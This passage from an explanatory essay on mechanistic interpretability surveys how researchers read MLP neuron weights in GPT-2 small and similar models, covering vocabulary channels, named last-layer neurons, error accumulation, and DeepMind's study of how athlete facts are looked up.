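The six earlier MLPs contain 18,432 neurons. The direct weight from each one is wᵤ · vₖ, where vₖ is the earlier neuron's output vector. These weights are as exact as the ones in layer 0, but they are informative only if we know what the earlier neurons represent. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about reverse-engineering neural networks, compares this to reading a computer program. A line such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. In layer 0, x is a token, but in layer 6 it is often the output of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

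One way around this is to skip the earlier neurons and translate a deep neuron's weights straight into vocabulary. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this with a method called ROTATE. They score a weight vector against every token and measure the kurtosis of the scores:

kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ / (standard deviation)⁴

High kurtosis means that a few tokens' scores stand out from the rest. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one token in a thousand had the same high score and all the others had zero, the kurtosis would be about 1,000. ROTATE turns the neuron's weight vector towards directions with high kurtosis, with a penalty for turning too far. It then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times in all. Each direction it finds is a "vocabulary channel", which should correspond to one of the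 neuron's roles.

To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe it and then write texts that matched the description and texts that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. They tried this on 100 random neurons from each of four layers and compared the channels with features from sparse autoencoders:

| Model and layer | Vocabulary channels | Better of two autoencoder baselines | Chance |
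|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the method did as well at layer 18 as at layer 4, which is evidence against the claim that only first-layer weights are readable in terms of tokens. Removing a channel from a neuron's weights also selectively suppressed the matching part of its behavior, so the channels help produce that behavior as well as describe it.

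Fewer than half the channels in Gemma-2-2B passed the test, which only requires a neuron to be more active on text that matches a channel's description than on other text. The descriptions also drew on passages that activated the channels, so they didn't come from the weights alone. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers whose weights line up well with the vocabulary. Even a good channel doesn't show which earlier components supply the neuron's input.

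Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small recognizes earlier tokens by their effective embeddings, MLP0(W_E), so scoring a deep neuron's input weights against those embeddings could work better than against W_E.

### Readable neurons in the last layer

At the other end of GPT-2 small, layer 11 is also close to the vocabulary, because only the final LayerNorm separates its output from the next-token scores. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, names 27 of the 3,072 neurons in its MLP:

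| Neurons | Described role |
|---|---|
| 5 | Push the prediction towards function words such as "the" and "in" |
| 10 | Lower the scores of wrong candidates, and in some cases repair word fragments |
| 5 | Detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks |
| 7 | Each track one property of predictable text |

The MLP helps less as more of the last seven neurons become active. On average, it raises the probability of the correct next token when up to four are active and lowers that probability when five or more are. Another of the named neurons, 2123, responds to word fragments and is suppressed at complete content words. The residual stream must therefore still distinguish fragments from whole words at layer 11, perhaps because the model must determine whether to output another piece.

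The named neurons account for only a small part of what the model does. Ablating the 20 neurons in the first three groups raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 2.1%, from 31.79 to 32.44. Balogh describes the remaining 3,040 or so neurons as entangled, and says the named neurons show how the layer behaves but are not its causal bottlenecks.

Balogh also surveyed the other layers and found no comparable structure. This would fit the idea that only the two ends of the model are readable, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey could have missed similar groups in other layers. The survey measured how often neurons fire together, as the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The known group in layer 11 reached 0.998 on this measure, but the highest value the automatic search found in that layer was 0.123, so the search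 apparently missed the group.

There is also some direct evidence of readable features in the layers between the two ends. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 small, whose features read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of later layers. On the greater-than task, the paper reports interpretable features, including some for whether a number is odd or even, and its account differs in places from the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found for the same task. The task is narrow and the features belong to a replacement for the MLPs, but they show that human-readable structure in GPT-2 small isn't confined to the first layer.

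### Errors that pass from layer to layer

Suppose that a simplified description of each layer adds an error of 1%, and that each layer multiplies any error it receives by a factor a:

error out = a × error in + 1%

| a | Error after 12 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.7% |
| 1.0 | 12% |
| 1.2 | 40% |

These values are invented, and the calculation assumes that all the errors point the same way. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 3.5% when a is 1. So layer descriptions of the same quality could be good enough for the whole model or nearly useless, depending on how sensitive the layers are.

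GPT-2 models seem to be most sensitive to changes at the start of the network. Lad and colleagues found that deleting a middle layer reduced performance modestly, while deleting layer 0 ruined it. A poor description of layer 0 could therefore do more harm than an equally poor description of layer 6.

The size of an error is also a bad guide to the harm it does. Balogh found that at tokens where layer 11's five function-word neurons are strongly active, they supply 54% of the size of the MLP's output, but ablating them raised perplexity by only 0.2%. The ten neurons that lower the scores of wrong candidates supply 23%, but ablating them raised perplexity by 1.3%. No later layer reads this output, so the comparison doesn't show how errors accumulate, but it shows why a small squared error can still do harm.

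Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a method that tests for harmful errors across a whole model. The work comes largely from Goodfire, an interpretability company. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

W = Σ_c a_c b_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the stream along one direction, b_c, and writes along one direction, a_c. The matrix Δ holds whatever the pieces leave out. For every token, a second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Braun and colleagues then multiply the piece by a number between g and 1 and require the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. A piece with an importance of 0 can therefore be fully on, fully off or anything in between, in any combination with the others. During training, an optimizer searches for the combinations that change the predictions most.

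The test is this severe because two pieces may cancel each other, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one alters it. A test that removed all supposedly unimportant pieces together would wrongly count both as unimportant. Because Braun and colleagues compare the model's final predictions, errors that grow through the layers also count against the decomposition.

They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that many of the pieces were interpretable and that some attention pieces spanned several heads. They also used the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the effect they expected. This is good evidence that one can describe weights beyond the first layer without separately approximating each layer's activations.

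But this model has only three layers after the first, compared with eleven in GPT-2 small. Researchers had applied an earlier version of the method to one layer of GPT-2 small, but did not check whether its pieces survive the most damaging combinations. People still interpret the pieces partly from the text that activates them, so confirming what a deep feature means remains a problem.

### From names to facts about people

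Researchers can use a word list to confirm that a neuron responds to "iens", but not that a vector represents "plays basketball", because the names of basketball players have no spelling in common. Models begin to compute such facts surprisingly early, at the last token of a name.

Geva and colleagues described this process in 2023, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. According to *Literature Review*, a summary of their paper, MLPs first add facts about the subject to its representation. Information about the relation in the prompt, such as ownership, then spreads to the end of the prompt, and attention heads in upper layers extract the answer. For a prompt about the owner of Beats Music, the heads extract "Apple" from the representation of "Beats Music". This enrichment resembles the extended embedding claim, except that the MLPs add information about a whole name instead of a single token.

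In *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, December 2023), a series of posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how the MLPs do this. They used Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From a larger set of athletes, they kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport (baseball, basketball or American football) a probability above 50%.

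They first simplified the circuit. For two-token names, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. MLP0 acts as a second embedding table, since in Pythia it sees only the current token. The vector that enters layer 2 is then roughly

A(first name) + B(surname) + constant

where A and B are lookup tables with one entry per token. MLPs 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. MLP1 contributes little. Much later, head 20 in layer 16 passes the sport on towards the output.

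The Google DeepMind team measured what some of these simplifications cost:

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model, on the selected athletes | 100% |
| Layers from 16 on replaced by a linear readout | 98% |
| Also without earlier text or attention after layer 1 | Up to 94% |
| The same, stopping after layer 6 | 85% |

Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. This is a mild form of the accumulation problem, as 85% accuracy is still far better than guessing among three sports.

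Up to this point, the account of GPT-2 small's early layers carries over well. Attention collects the parts of the name, and MLPs respond to the combination. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, later found that several independent mechanisms each add to the correct answer's score, so extracting a fact is more complicated than reading one stored answer.

### Where the neuron-level explanation stalled

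The simplest explanation of MLPs 2 to 6, which the Google DeepMind team called single-step detokenization, failed in several ways. Under this hypothesis, each neuron in a set would work like the invented "sapiens" detector, firing on certain full names and writing out all the information the model stores about those people, independently of the other MLPs.

Performance fell when the researchers cut the connections between these MLPs, most of all when they cut the paths from MLP2. Cutting them should have done no harm if the neurons worked independently. The effects of ablating a neuron were also almost uncorrelated across nine facts about Michael Jordan, although they should have been similar if the same neurons supplied every fact about a person. The one moderate correlation was between his draft year and an Olympic year, perhaps because both answers are years.

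They also used the interaction measure that distinguishes a pair detector from a neuron that responds separately to each piece. If the neurons that affect the sport readout combined the two names themselves, nearly all of the interaction should arise in their own GELU, but the median share was about 23%. Most of the interaction was already present in the neurons' input, so earlier MLPs must have begun combining the names.

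A second hypothesis, hash and lookup, allowed for this. The first few MLPs would scramble each full name into a vector nearly at right angles to the vectors for all other names, including those that share a token with it. Later MLPs would then look up the sport. Scrambling would prevent false alarms in neurons that respond to several names, such as a neuron that fires on "Michael Duncan" because it responds to both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan".

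Pure scrambling should leave no usable information about the sport, but linear probes got steadily better at reading it through layers 2 to 4. The MLPs also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which a general-purpose scrambler wouldn't do. However, most of the MLPs went 60–70% of the way towards removing the additive structure of the two names, which is evidence for some scrambling. A mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, but such a loose hypothesis is hard to refute.

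One neuron in layer 5 did look meaningful. It was more active on baseball players than on other athletes, and replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But in Wikipedia text, it also fired on "External" in "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues had not found a neuron-level explanation when they stopped after six or seven months of full-time work. The experiment itself may be part of the reason. Five MLPs with about 50,000 neurons in total store far more than 1,500 sports facts, so many different explanations fit the data. The researchers suggested treating the early layers as a black box that produces a "multi-token embedding", and studying what this vector represents and how later layers use it. The idea of an extended embedding still describes what the early layers do, without explaining how.

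### Whether early layers read only nearby text

If early layers only joined nearby tokens and looked up what they mean, a researcher could at least limit a word list to the last few tokens. Nanda and colleagues tested this by cutting long passages from the Pile, a large text collection, down to their last few tokens. They subtracted the average residual stream, then used cosine similarity to compare the stream at the final token before and after the cut.

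With five tokens left, the similarity fell gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10 and then levelled off. It was much higher than with one token left, even just after layer 0, so the first layer already uses neighbouring tokens. But it was below 1 from the start, and even leaving ten tokens usually wasn't enough to bring it to 1. A similarity of 0.9 means the two vectors share about 81% of their squared length, so even a high value can leave room for information from further back.

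The type of token made a large difference. After layer 0, ten tokens of text were enough to reproduce the vectors for most word pieces and ordinary words almost exactly. The match was worse for common words such as "the", and worse still for punctuation. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has to combine word fragments with their neighbours before it can do much else with them, while it can start to collect information about a longer passage at a comma straight away.

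One reader objected that the curves for five and ten tokens fell almost in parallel, which would mean the same layers read at both distances. One of the researchers replied that both distances count as short range. The exchange shows how loosely the hypothesis defines "local". Measuring how far back each head attends would test the hypothesis more directly.

The hypothesis can hold only loosely in GPT-2 small, because half the heads in layer 0 average over about 50 tokens and help drive neurons that respond to British or religious text. It is still easier to confirm what these neurons respond to than to confirm a feature for "plays basketball". A word list can show what each token adds to the neurons' input, but it can't do this for the basketball feature, whose evidence comes from particular combinations of names.

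### When a lookup table may be the only explanation

The Google DeepMind team argues that some computations may have no better explanation than a table of inputs and outputs. The argument concerns pure memorization, where knowing some answers doesn't help with the others. For example, knowing one basketball player's team is almost no help in predicting another's.

Explaining a computation in steps requires intermediate features that many examples share and that help to determine the answer. A pure memorization task has no such features. Describing a neuron as a weighted list, such as 3 for LeBron James plus 1 for Aaron Judge, is always possible but only restates the neuron's outputs. The team also trained small networks to memorize random labels for pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all the data.

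Real tasks rarely require only memorization. Most English plurals follow a rule, but exceptions such as "children" must be memorized, and some surnames give a hint about an athlete's sport. The argument applies only to the part that no rule covers. It also leaves open whether the storage is organized in a way people could understand. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store chosen facts without any training, so the builder knows how the storage works. A trained model may store facts quite differently, and Dugan and colleagues still call the mechanisms of fact storage unclear.

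Other failures look more like limits of present methods. LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast of essays from the forum, covers AlgZoo, a set of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Its creators report that they haven't fully understood one with 432 parameters, while MLP0 has about 11,000 times as many. The essay's case studies are networks that find the second-largest number in a sequence. That task follows a rule, so memorization is a poor explanation for the failure.

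The argument about memorization, if it is right, applies to early layers as well as deep ones. GPT-2 small had to memorize that " sap" and "iens" together spell a word for humans, because neither piece has that meaning alone. Researchers can describe such cases in the early layers because they can look up the pairs, even if they don't know how the neurons store them. Some later computations, such as matching a verb to its subject, follow rules that cover far more sentences than anyone could list. Once researchers identify the features involved, those computations might have shorter explanations than the word pairs.
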